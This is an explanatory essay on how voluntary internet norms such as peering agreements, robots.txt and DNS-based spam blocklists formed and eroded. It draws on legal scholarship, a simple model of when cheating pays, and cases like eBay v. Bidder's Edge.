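# How Voluntary Technical Norms on the Internet Formed, Held and Eroded

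## Why rivals follow rules that no law imposes

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks, and much of its daily operation depends on rules that no legislature passed and no court enforces. Website owners use a small text file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to leave certain pages alone. Mail operators share blocklists of internet addresses from which their servers refuse mail. Browser makers decide which organisations, called certificate authorities, may vouch that an encryption key belongs to a given website. The firms that follow these rules often compete with one another, and some could make money by breaking them. Some of the rules have held for decades, while others have weakened, most visibly robots.txt since AI companies began to collect web pages in bulk. AI developers also have informal safety rules that began without any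 law behind them, and the internet provides a long record of how well such rules hold up.

### Norms, standards, contracts and laws

A voluntary norm is a shared rule that actors follow without a legal duty. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson, in *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, sorts rules by who enforces them. The state enforces laws, and organisations enforce rules on their members through disciplinary committees. When a contract is breached, the wronged party acts on the breach and can usually go to court if necessary. No one is appointed to enforce a norm, but the person wronged may retaliate, a stranger who hears the story may refuse to deal with the offender, and the offender may feel guilty enough to stop.

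Technical standards differ from norms because hardly anyone gains by departing from them. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a network that invented its own protocol would cut itself off. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), treats conventions such as traffic rules similarly, as cases where each person mostly wants to do what the others do. Social norms apply to harder situations, where interests conflict even though everyone could gain from cooperating. Robots.txt involves both, since its syntax is a standard and obeying the file is a norm.

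Some scholars define a norm as more than a shared rule. *Norms in Law and Economics* uses "norm" only for regular behaviour that comes with a feeling of obligation, and "convention" for regular behaviour without one. By that definition, a company that obeys robots.txt only to avoid the consequences of disobeying is not following a norm. The wider definition applies whatever the motive, which is useful when the motive is in dispute.

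### Reputation, reciprocity and gatekeepers

Cheating means breaking a norm while others keep to it. Three things can make it unattractive.

Reputation is what others know about an actor's past conduct and use to decide how to treat that actor. It works through people who were not involved in the original wrong. For *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), later expanded into *Order without Law* (1991), Ellickson asked landowners in Shasta County, California, how they dealt with stray cattle. One described deliberately spreading gossip about a cattleman who had been rude when he came to collect his animals, after which the cattleman apologised.

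Reciprocity means following a rule because the other side gives something of value in return. Two parties can sustain it even if no one else knows about it, as long as each can tell whether the other is still doing its part and can stop doing its own.

A gatekeeper controls something others need and can shut them out of it. FIFA, football's world federation, is one. After the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an opponent at the 2014 World Cup, Brazilian prosecutors did nothing, the bitten man did not sue, and no opponent is known to have retaliated on the field. FIFA banned Suárez for four months from the matches it supervised and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. As Ellickson observes, the harsh punishment came from a private association. Browser makers hold similar power over certificate authorities.

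### Peering, or reciprocity with little else

Peering between internet carriers is an unusually clear case of reciprocity. A small network normally buys transit, which means it pays a larger carrier to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two carriers whose customers want to reach each other can instead peer, which means they directly exchange traffic bound for each other's customers, usually without payment. Each saves what a third network would have charged to carry that traffic, and the data take a shorter path.

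Networks rarely put their interconnection agreements in writing. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that supports the exchange points where networks meet, has surveyed carriers about these agreements. *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011) covered 142,210 agreements reported by carriers from 96 countries, of which 698, or 0.49%, were written contracts. *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016) covered 1,935,822 agreements, of which 1,347, or 0.07%, were written contracts. In 99.98% of all the agreements in the 2016 survey, each side gave and received the same terms. Several operators told Woodcock and Frigino that they expected the written share to keep shrinking, because networks continued to exchange traffic without a new contract after the old one expired or a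 larger company absorbed one of the signatories.

Peering agreements made by handshake still have terms. It is commonly understood that peers exchange only the routes that lead to their own customers, use version 4 of BGP, and take reasonable care to help stop abuse of the network. The BGP term is a standard, but the other two are norms, and a network can profit by breaking them. For instance, it could send a peer traffic bound for destinations other than the peer's customers, and so get transit for free that it should be paying for.

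The survey respondents volunteered, and Woodcock and Adhikari concede that no complete list of peering agreements exists to check the sample against. Careless answers are a smaller concern, since the two parties' answers matched 98.71% of the time when both replied in 2016. The way agreements are counted matters more. Most of the pairs in the data come from multilateral agreements, under which every member of an exchange peers with every other. The largest, in Jakarta, had more than 1,000 members and so produced hundreds of thousands of pairs. During the 2021 round, an operator asked what to report if he had an agreement with the exchange but none with its individual members. Woodcock (2021), in *PCH Peering Survey 2021*, replied that the question was only about a bilateral contract between the two networks. A pair can therefore count as a handshake agreement even if both networks have signed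 something with the exchange. The surveys also count every pair equally, however much traffic it exchanges. They show that a typical pair of peers has no contract with each other, but they don't show how much of the internet's traffic flows on those terms.

Peering ends when one network no longer finds the exchange worthwhile, and either network can take down the link without going to court. *Anatomy of the Internet Peering Disputes* (2014) attributes disputes to imbalance between the partners, and *Selfish peering and routing in the Internet* reports that many providers broke off agreements because traffic, benefits or costs had become lopsided.

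Peering also has gatekeepers. Woodcock and Frigino single out dominant carriers with many subscribers whom nobody can reach by another route. Such a carrier can charge outside companies for access to its subscribers, and it has far fewer interconnections than its size would predict. Woodcock and Frigino call this abuse. The carrier could answer that it bears most of the cost of a lopsided exchange, and the dispute overlaps with the larger one over network neutrality. Exclusion is less effective when the excluded networks have alternatives. In the mid-1990s, a group of carriers that called themselves "tier-1" peered with one another and nominally refused everyone else. Smaller networks responded by peering aggressively among themselves, and their share of the market outgrew that of the tier-1 group.

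### When cheating pays

Some arithmetic makes the comparison between these cases more exact. In each round, which might be a month, a firm decides whether to follow a norm. Cheating gains the firm an extra g in that round. With probability q, others catch it and permanently shut it out from the next round onward, which leaves it worse off by l in every later round. The firm values a sum due next round at d times the same sum now, where d is between 0 and 1. If d = 0.9, 100 next round is worth as much to the firm as 90 now.

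What does being shut out cost, seen from today? The firm loses l next round, worth d × l now, then l again the round after, worth d² × l, and so on. The sum is

d × l + d² × l + d³ × l + … = d × l ÷ (1 − d).

Since the firm pays this only if others catch it, the expected cost of cheating is q times that amount. Cooperation pays when the expected cost is at least as large as the gain:

q × d × l ÷ (1 − d) ≥ g.

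Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives the cheating condition:

**d × q × l ≥ (1 − d) × g.**

A firm that means to cheat in every round until someone catches it faces exactly the same test. Let V be the value of that plan compared with cooperating. The firm collects g now. With probability 1 − q it escapes and starts the next round where it began, which is worth d × V. With probability q it begins to pay the permanent loss. So

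V = g + d × (1 − q) × V − q × d × l ÷ (1 − d),

and V is positive only when g exceeds q × d × l ÷ (1 − d). If a single act of cheating does not pay, a career of it does not pay either.

| d | Gain from cheating, g | Loss per round once shut out, l | Total loss, valued today | Lowest q at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 18 | about 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 18 | about 0.56 |
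| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, even quite poor policing deters cheating, because a 6% chance of losing 18 outweighs a certain gain of 1. If the gain rises to 10 and the loss stays at 2, others must catch the firm more than half the time. When the loss is 0.1, a firm that is shut out for ever loses 0.9 in today's terms, less than a single round of cheating brings in, so even certain detection does not deter it. The impatient firm in the last row halves the value of each successive round, perhaps because it doubts that it will still be in business, and needs about nine times as much policing as the patient firm in the top row.

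The probability q is the chance that somebody notices the cheating, works out who did it and is willing to act. Peering makes cheating easier to notice and trace because the traffic arrives on the receiving network's own link. If q is 1 and d is 0.9, a loss per round of one ninth of the gain is enough to keep a peer honest. Reputation raises q by spreading news of an offence, and raises l when more people act on it. A gatekeeper mainly raises l, since the loss may be the whole of a firm's business.

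In one of Ellickson's ranching cases, l is close to zero. Frank Ellis (a pseudonym) let his herds wander over his neighbours' land near the hamlet of Oak Run. Everyone knew and the neighbours gossiped, but Ellis did not care what they thought of him. They then reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, thinking he would at least care about the opinion of other big ranchers, but he did not. One neighbour eventually sued and settled for $300 in damages and $100 towards his lawyer's fees, all of which Ellis's insurance company paid. More gossip would have achieved nothing, since detection was already complete.

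### What the arithmetic leaves out

The condition assumes a single, permanent punishment, which is harsher than what most working systems of norms impose. In the tournaments in Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds. In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's previous move, so it punished a defection at once and resumed cooperating as soon as the opponent did. Permanent exclusion deters more per offence, but one honest mistake or false accusation can destroy a relationship that both sides valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) adds that late or disproportionate punishment works badly because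 people often find it hard to understand.

Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed jointly, some of them for centuries. One feature the durable systems shared was graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. A token fine makes l too small to deter anyone by itself, but the offender learns from it that someone is watching, which ought to raise his estimate of q. Everyone else learns the same thing.

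Ellickson found a similar ladder in Shasta County. Most owners put up with small losses. A rancher who found a neighbour's animal in his herd might feed it for months, at a cost of $10 to $100, and ask for nothing. The next step was gossip, followed by rougher self-help, such as driving the stray cattle somewhere inconvenient for their owner or threatening to shoot them. Complaints to county officials ranked higher, and claims for money, with or without a lawyer, were at the top. People mostly did all this without regard to the legal rule. Cattle owners were liable for damage by strays on unfenced land in some parts of the county but not in others, yet ranchers in both held that a man should keep his cattle off his neighbour's grass.

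Those ranchers also dealt with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to go on doing so. They kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these dealings. Larry Brennan, who lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to Ellis's cattle, turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. The model leaves this out because it has only a single g and a single l. Firms that deal with each other in many areas can punish an offence in one area by retaliating in another, and they can also let an offence go because they are ahead elsewhere.

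The model also doesn't account for whether the punisher wants to punish. Shutting someone out usually harms the punisher too. A network that takes down a peering link, for example, loses the free route itself. An actor that gains little from a norm may therefore leave enforcement to others.

A sense of duty also leads some people to follow rules. When Kevin O'Hara's cattle broke through a fence and destroyed a neighbour's corn, a loss of under $100, he had to work hard to make the neighbour accept his money. He insisted because he "felt responsible", and Ellickson thought he would have felt the same where the law imposed no liability. Such a person would feel guilty about cheating, so q hardly matters. But duty is a weak basis for a general explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people had generally absorbed norms into their characters, norms would change slowly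 and nobody's compliance would depend on what others did. The evidence goes against both predictions. Duty is even less likely to explain how companies behave, because only the people who work in them can feel guilt, and those people leave.

In Bicchieri's theory, people's willingness to follow a social norm depends on what they believe about others. She defines a rule as a social norm in a group when enough members know that it applies to a given kind of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, possibly under threat of sanctions. If people stop believing that others comply, they go back to acting selfishly, as they would without the norm. How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person.

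That variation can determine whether a norm survives a single defection. Suppose ten firms follow a norm. One would follow it alone, the next needs one other follower, the next needs two, and so on up to a firm that needs all nine others. The norm is stable while all ten comply. If the most demanding firm leaves, the rest stay, because each still sees eight others and needs no more than eight. But if the firm that would have complied alone leaves because its gain from cheating has grown, the firm that needed nine others sees only eight and leaves too. The firm that needed eight then sees seven and leaves, and so on until none remain.

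The cheating condition contains nothing of this kind, because its firm looks only at its own gains and losses. Under that condition, better measurement of compliance raises q and can only strengthen a norm. Bicchieri, by contrast, hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour may outlast others because nobody can see who is complying, and may then decay very quickly once the scale of the deviance becomes public.

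## How robots.txt works and why search engines obeyed it

In 1993 the people who wrote crawlers, which they usually called robots, and the people who ran websites read the same mailing list, www-talk. The index of the list's archive for that summer (WWW Talk, 1993) lists messages from Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and Marc Andreessen, who was writing the Mosaic browser, as well as developers of server software and administrators of single sites. In July, Steve Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked anyone running a robot to post its address so that he could separate its visits from other visits in the statistics for his server at Xerox.

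### A rule agreed on a mailing list

Other administrators had worse problems than muddled statistics. In 1993 the novelist Charles Stross, who then worked for the software company SCO in London, wrote a robot to teach himself Perl. His tests always started from the same site, whose connection was less than a quarter as fast as SCO's, and they saturated the line. The site's administrator sent an angry email telling him to look for a file named robots.txt and to fetch nothing under the paths it listed, or "I'll kvetch at your boss". Stross told this story in a comment on filthy light thief's *Can't we talk to the humans and work together?* (2017), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. He added that the administrator later turned the idea into the standard, which would make him Martijn Koster, who ran a server at the British company Nexor. Koster remembered a different trigger. He told the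 journalist Lem Bingley in about 1996 that two robots had visited his site in 1994, and that one had made requests so fast that his machine went down.

Koster's first remedy, *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (Koster, 1993), asked robot writers to name each robot, leave an email address, and fetch one page a minute, or preferably one every five minutes, instead of one a second. It also listed bad examples, including a robot that had fetched the same hundred or so documents three times in four days.

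On 25 February 1994, in *Spiders, Robots and Web Wanderers*, Koster (1994) proposed to the www-talk mailing list a way for each site to state whether it wanted robots and, if so, in which parts. He asked the list not to argue again about whether robots were good or bad, since they would never go away. His proposal required no changes to servers, browsers or the web's protocol, and he reported that the major robot writers were in favour.

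The discussion continued on a separate list for robots, where most robot authors and other interested people reached a consensus on 30 June. Koster's *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) described the rule as a facility that robot authors offered to the web, with a warning that nobody enforced it and that some robots might never use it. On 3 July, little more than four months after the February message, Koster told www-talk that most of the robots in operation already used the rule or had promised to support it soon (Koster, 1994).

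The shared mailing lists contributed a good deal to the speed. On them, a robot's author heard complaints directly from the people whose servers the robot visited, in front of colleagues whose opinion mattered to him. In October 1994 Nick Arnett of Verity, a search-software company, warned that his firm's robot would hit servers "fairly hard" while it built an index for a web conference. Roy Fielding, another subscriber, called this irresponsible and asked for a delay of 15 to 30 seconds between requests. In *No Nasty Robots!*, Connolly (1994) added that his company's robot visited no site more than once a minute, that this had taken only a few hours to arrange, and that people on the net would not be pleased if Arnett disregarded Koster's guidelines. Arnett (1994) replied on the list the same day, suggesting that people could index their own sites and send him the results.

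Koster also published a list of active robots, partly so that administrators could look up unfamiliar ones. In *Robots in the Web*, Koster (1995) thought that this list put some pressure on robot authors to behave. He called the exclusion standard voluntary but very simple to implement, and backed by "considerable public pressure". Still, in the week he wrote the paper, a robot crashed his server by making 170 requests in quick succession.

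### How a crawler reads the file

The current version of the rules dates from 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued RFC 9309. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, require a site to put its rules in a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of its address. A short file might look like this:

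```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/public/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GreedyBot
Disallow: /
```

Before it fetches anything else, a crawler asks for this file and looks for its own name, ignoring capitals. Each group of rules in the file opens with one or more user-agent lines naming the crawlers it covers. The group with the asterisk covers every crawler that has no group of its own. ExampleBot has its own group, so the asterisk rules don't apply to it. It has to keep out of /drafts/ but may fetch the search pages and the whole archive. A site owner who wants the general rules to cover ExampleBot must repeat them in its group. GreedyBot may fetch nothing except robots.txt itself, which is open to all crawlers.

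The crawler then compares the path of the page it wants with each allow and disallow line in its group, starting from the first character. For example, NewsBot, which has no group of its own, wants /archive/public/1998.html. Two lines match the beginning of that path: "Disallow: /archive/" (9 characters in the path) and "Allow: /archive/public/" (16 characters). The crawler follows the longest match, so NewsBot may fetch the page. It may not fetch /archive/1998.html, because only the disallow line matches, or /searchlight.html, because that path begins with /search. It may fetch any page that no line matches, such as /about.html. If an allow line and a disallow line are equivalent, the crawler should follow the allow line.

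A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should not normally use it for more than 24 hours, so a change in a site's rules ought to take effect within a day. If the file is missing or the server returns any other error code from 400 to 499, the crawler may fetch anything on the site, since a missing file suggests that the owner set no rules. If the server fails (codes 500 to 599) or the network does, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, because the site may have rules that the crawler cannot see. After a long failure, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using its old copy.

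All of these steps take place inside the crawler. It chooses its own name, and the server will send it a disallowed page unless the owner has set up some other barrier. Koster, Illyes and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommend security measures, such as passwords, for anything private. They also warn that listing a path in the file makes that path public. In 2002 the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog a report in The Register that attackers had got into the website of the American record industry's trade association through an administration page that was listed in robots.txt and had no password.

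### Pages in return for visitors

Search engines had no duty to follow these steps. Their arrangement with sites resembled peering, since search engines needed pages, sites needed people to find them, and the two sides rarely signed an agreement. Wong (1997), in *Web Client Programming with Perl*, remarked that many administrators welcomed robots because they saw no other way for search engines to list their sites and attract customers.

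Koster had already asked robot authors to "do something back" for the people whose resources they used, for instance by publishing their results. In 1995 he suggested that the community might accept a robot whose data everyone could use, but not one that worked for a single user.

An experiment by the consulting firm Andersen showed how much a site's willingness to admit a robot depended on what it got in return. In June 1995 Andersen launched BargainFinder, a service that looked up the price of a CD in nine online record shops and listed the results together. According to Bingley, Andersen did not ask the shops first, and they found as many as 2,000 visits a day from the service in their logs. Several blocked it. Other shops that BargainFinder did not cover wrote to ask for inclusion, and some made its visits easier. The service sent shops customers who had already seen their competitors'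 prices, so a shop's view of it probably depended on how low its own prices were.

Obeying robots.txt was almost no burden for a search engine. The crawler had to fetch one small file per site, and programmers who used a common Perl library did not have to write the code to read it. In about 1996 Koster told Bingley that fewer than 5% of sites had a robots.txt file, according to figures from the search company Digital. He suspected that many of those files made no sense. Some administrators, puzzled by repeated requests for a file they had never heard of, had put up one that asked the robot who it was.

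Search engines also had little to gain from disobeying. Koster's early examples of areas to exclude were temporary files, duplicated material and scripts that could trap a robot by generating endless pages. A search engine had little use for any of these and often benefited from the warning. In the previous section's cheating condition, the gain g was therefore close to zero and sometimes negative, so even weak punishment was enough to secure compliance.

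Site owners could punish crawlers that ignored robots.txt, because a well-behaved crawler gave its name with every request and owners could look for it in their logs. Wong warned that a programmer who ignored the file risked being thought a cad, and that persistent offenders could be locked out and their bosses could receive angry complaints. Ellickson found a similar progression among ranchers, who went from gossip to self-help to the authorities.

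But the threat of a block was stronger against some robots than others. BargainFinder had nine shops and lost several. Lycos and AltaVista each stored links to more than 16 million addresses, so losing one site would hardly have affected them. A large engine also had a reputation to protect, and its results were public, so an owner who found a barred page there could at least ask how it got there. Still, search engines probably obeyed more because they had little to gain from cheating than because they feared a block by any one site.

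### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

The balance was different for a firm that wanted the pages a site was withholding. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, collected listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that buyers could search them together. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The company must have known about the norm. In June 1997, before its website opened, one of its founders took part in an email exchange in which one of the participants wrote that "well-behaved robots are still expected to check the robots.txt file".

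According to federal judge Whyte's ruling in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), in April 1999 eBay allowed Bidder's Edge to crawl its site for 90 days while the two negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a user requested it, which would put less load on eBay's computers. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings into its own database in advance, which made its searches faster. They failed to agree, and Bidder's Edge stopped crawling when eBay asked it to in late August or early September.

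In October, Bidder's Edge learned that other aggregators were listing eBay's auctions, and on 2 November it announced that it had resumed listing them too. This is much what Bicchieri's theory would predict of someone who follows a norm only while enough others do. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it believed the crawler was using. Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which made its requests seem to come from elsewhere, and kept crawling at about 100,000 requests a day. eBay sued in December.

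In May 2000, Judge Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's auction listings without written permission, finding that eBay was likely to win its trespass claim. By eBay's own estimate, the crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of requests to the site, and eBay could not connect any breakdown or lost customer to it. But Whyte reasoned that if he refused the order, other aggregators would do the same and overload the system. One of eBay's experts wrote that "only a few more" such companies with "rude robots" would cripple eBay, though by his own figure, four more crawlers of that size would have added only about 6% to the load. Another expert considered 30 or 40 more, which would have increased the load by roughly half.

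In eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* (2001), eBay's lawyer Jay Monahan likened robots.txt to a no-trespassing sign and said that the court had agreed. This is only partly right. Judge Whyte noted that eBay told automated visitors it did not permit their access, but eBay had also objected by telephone and letter, and Bidder's Edge had used proxies to get around its blocks. The order doesn't settle whether ignoring robots.txt alone would have been enough. By the time of the article, the two companies had settled and Bidder's Edge had closed its service.

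Obeying the file did not always protect a search engine in court either. Willison noted in 2002 that a Danish judge had ruled for a newspaper against a search engine that linked directly to the paper's articles, even though the engine's crawler followed robots.txt.

Koster was uneasy about the file's new role. He told eWeek that its purpose was to let administrators give information to a robot, and "that's where it ends". He thought owners who used it merely to keep robots away from pages anyone could read were threatening the openness of the internet, and that some robots, such as those looking for copyright infringement, might have good reason to ignore it. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) had wanted any future version to be published as a formal internet or web standard, but in 2001 he had no plans to take it to a standards body and thought it might be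 no bad thing if an informal convention carried less weight in court.

### The Internet Archive's exception

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps old copies of web pages and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. It objected to robots.txt because site owners wrote their files for search engines. A shop might bar robots from duplicate pages or large files to improve its search ranking or save on hosting costs, while the Archive wanted complete copies of everything.

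The Archive made the problem worse by using a site's current robots.txt to decide whether to show copies it had made years before. When a business closed and somebody else bought the domain name, the new owner often put up a file that barred all robots, and the old site's history vanished from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive reported in *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017) that it received inquiries and complaints about such disappearances almost daily.

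In April 2017 the Internet Archive announced that it was looking to stop consulting robots.txt more broadly, having done so for American government and military sites a few months earlier without problems. Owners could still have their sites removed by sending an email. Intoli's *Analyzing One Million robots.txt Files*, a post on a company blog, overstated this as a decision to ignore the files altogether. Archive-It, the Archive's subscription service for other institutions, advises users who meet a blocked site to contact its owner first, but lets them set a rule to ignore the file.

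The Archive broke the letter of the norm openly, explained why, and gave owners another way to opt out, so it risked its reputation less than a secret offender would have. Some commenters on the announcement were still angry, including one who had marked his pages as not for archiving and wanted them to stay temporary. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, later argued that robots.txt files were a poor guide to what owners wanted. His *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* gives the example of the Library of Congress, whose website had an entry that did not reflect the library's policy and that proved impossible in practice to get removed.

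Apple also reinterpreted the file in 2017. Its crawler, Applebot, would fetch whatever a site allowed Google's crawler to fetch, unless the site barred Applebot by name. Apple therefore treated a site that blocked every robot except Google's as open to Applebot too. Both organisations that departed from the convention could say that site owners had not really had them in mind when writing their rules.

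### From custom to standard

On 1 July 2019 Google announced that it had worked with Koster, site owners and other search engines to write the rules down and submit them to the IETF. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), it did so because the protocol had never become an official standard and developers had interpreted it somewhat differently for 25 years. The differences are easy to see by comparing the 1994 text with RFC 9309 and with Koster's *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996), a draft that never became a standard.

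| Situation | 1994 text | 1996 draft | RFC 9309 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allow line and a disallow line both match | has no allow lines | the earlier line wins | the longer match wins |
| How long a crawler may use its copy of the file | not stated | 7 days by default | 24 hours |
| The server refuses access to the file (code 401 or 403) | not stated | treat the site as closed | may fetch anything |
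| The server fails | not stated | put off the visit | treat the site as closed |

NewsBot could not have fetched /archive/public/1998.html under the 1996 draft, because "Disallow: /archive/" comes before the allow line. RFC 9309, which had three Google employees among its four authors, permits the fetch. Two crawler operators could therefore have treated the same page differently while each believed they were obeying the owner. Such disagreements make cheating harder to recognise, so a written standard helps even if it adds no penalty.

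By then the file was very widely used. Google counted about half a billion websites that relied on it in 2019. In 2024 Gary Illyes wrote in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that more than 4 billion hosts used it, but the two counts aren't comparable because one website can have several hosts. Illyes, who works at Google and co-wrote the RFC, called the protocol an "honor system" and said there would always be firewalls for crawlers that misbehaved.

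He also wrote that the vast majority of crawler operators obeyed the file, but he gave figures only for how many hosts used it. The earlier evidence of compliance is no stronger. In 1994 Koster reported what robot authors did or had promised to do. Two years later he told Bingley that they had adopted the standard with "one or two notable exceptions". Whyte wrote that major search engines such as Yahoo!, Google, Excite and AltaVista appeared to respect the standard, basing this on a declaration that eBay had filed. Bidder's Edge replied that searches on those engines returned eBay pages, but Whyte pointed out that the engines could have collected them with eBay's consent or by hand.

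Researchers did not measure compliance with robots.txt at large scale until 2025, when a Duke University team presented a study at the Internet Measurement Conference, according to the web-automation company TinyFish. The claim that the norm held for its first 25 years therefore rests mostly on the conduct of search engines, which had their own interest in good relations with sites. By contrast, eWeek wrote in 2001 that many robots ignored the file, and Intoli's post reported that smaller scrapers seldom respected it and that larger projects were increasingly doing the same.

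## How mail servers refuse spammers together

Search engines obeyed robots.txt largely because they gained little by ignoring it. Senders of spam, or unsolicited bulk email, face the opposite incentives. Each extra message costs the sender almost nothing, while the receiving side pays for the server and storage it uses, and someone has to spend time deleting it.

### Why asking spammers to stop fails

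In 2008 Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, in *Spamalytics*, measured how much a spam campaign earns. They infiltrated a working botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. In 26 days the botnet sent about 350 million of these advertisements, and 28 people tried to place orders, worth roughly $2,700 in total. At a price of one cent per thousand messages, the campaign would have cost $3,500 and lost money.

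Rao and Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Both figures are rough, but they suggest about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue.

Ordinary disapproval does not deter spammers, because they have no continuing relationship with the people they write to and can hide who they are. Early public lists named the email addresses that spam came from. According to CircleID's *Anti Spam Virus Trench Warfare*, by a man who helped maintain one of these lists for Concordia University in Montreal, spammers responded by forging their addresses. They then began to send mail through open relays, which are servers that pass on mail from anybody to anybody. In terms of the cheating condition, spammers had almost no chance of being caught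 and faced almost no penalty if they were.

The law didn't help much either. Salon (1998) reported that the American Congress had passed no spam legislation that year and still hoped for self-regulation. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously in 2003, but the act lets companies send unsolicited advertising if they identify themselves honestly and let people opt out. Two decades later, stopping spam still falls mostly to individuals and private companies, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology.

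A mail server can refuse mail from a spammer, but he then loses access only to that server's users. To hurt him, many servers have to refuse his mail at about the same time, and they need a way to recognise him. The best one available is the internet address of the machine that connects to them, because a sender who forged it would not receive the server's replies and could not complete the delivery.

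### A lookup, step by step

Blocklists let servers share such addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that normally turns a name such as example.com into an internet address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), published as RFC 5782, describes the method. Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.10 connects to a mail server whose administrator has chosen to use a list at bad.example.com.

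1. The server reverses the four parts of the address, which gives 10.2.0.192.
2. It adds the list's domain and asks DNS for the address of 10.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. If the list has an entry for the machine, the answer is an address in the range 127.0.0.0/8 (every address that begins with 127), by convention 127.0.0.2. If it has none, DNS replies that no such name exists.
4. If an address comes back, the server typically refuses the connection. If none does, the server tries the next list its administrator has chosen, and accepts the connection if the sender is on none of them.

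An entry for a machine on the list might look like this:

```
10.2.0.192.bad.example.com    A      127.0.0.2
10.2.0.192.bad.example.com    TXT    "Spam received from this address"
```

The second line gives the reason for the listing. Many servers include it in the error message, so the sender can find out which list to complain to.

The address has to be reversed because domain names put their most general part last, while internet addresses put it first. Reversing it lets one entry, *.2.0.192.bad.example.com, cover all 256 addresses that start with 192.0.2. The answers start with 127 because a computer uses those addresses only to reach itself, so a program that mistook an answer for a real destination would not contact any other machine.

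One answer can also combine several reasons for a listing. If 127.0.0.2 stands for open relays and 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware, the last digits are added, so a machine that is both gets 127.0.0.6. An administrator can act on one reason and ignore the other, or assign points to each listing for a spam filter to add to its other evidence. Most servers that check a combined list refuse mail from every machine on it, whatever the reason.

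### From one engineer's list to a boycott

In 1997 two well-known internet engineers, Paul Vixie and Dave Rand, began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam or behaved in other ways they objected to. They first distributed it through BGP, and networks using this feed dropped all traffic from those addresses, including web pages. Many administrators wanted to block only mail, so Vixie and Rand added a DNS version, which soon became more popular. The list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), and the organisation that ran it as the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS).

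Notes from a 1999 class at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which Vixie took part, describe how the boycott grew. He blocked spammers on his own systems and many others followed his lead, particularly members of the North American Network Operators' Group, a group of engineers who ran networks and met three times a year. His power came from the number of subscribers. By then MAPS had three full-time staff and five volunteers, who added about 80 spammers a week and removed about half as many.

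MAPS could not block anyone's mail itself. Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001), by a former employee, points out that the list affected only servers whose administrators had set them up to consult it. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, also published as RFC 6471, similarly treat a list as an opinion and hold the administrator who acts on it responsible for the result. But administrators who use the same list refuse the same senders without ever talking to each other, and by 2012 tens of thousands of sites used the popular lists. For a listed sender, the effect is close to that of a formal agreement to refuse his mail.

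The sanction was strongest against internet providers, because they had ordinary customers to lose. MAPS listed the sources of spam and also networks that allowed open relays or provided what it called spam support services. A provider might earn $1,000 a month from a spammer and $20 a month from each of its other customers. If MAPS lists only the spammer's address, the provider can move him to another and keep his money. If MAPS lists the provider's whole block of addresses, its other customers' mail bounces, and the spammer is no longer worth keeping once more than 50 of them leave. The threat puts pressure on the one party that can easily discipline the spammer, since the provider knows who he is, has a contract with him and can disconnect him.

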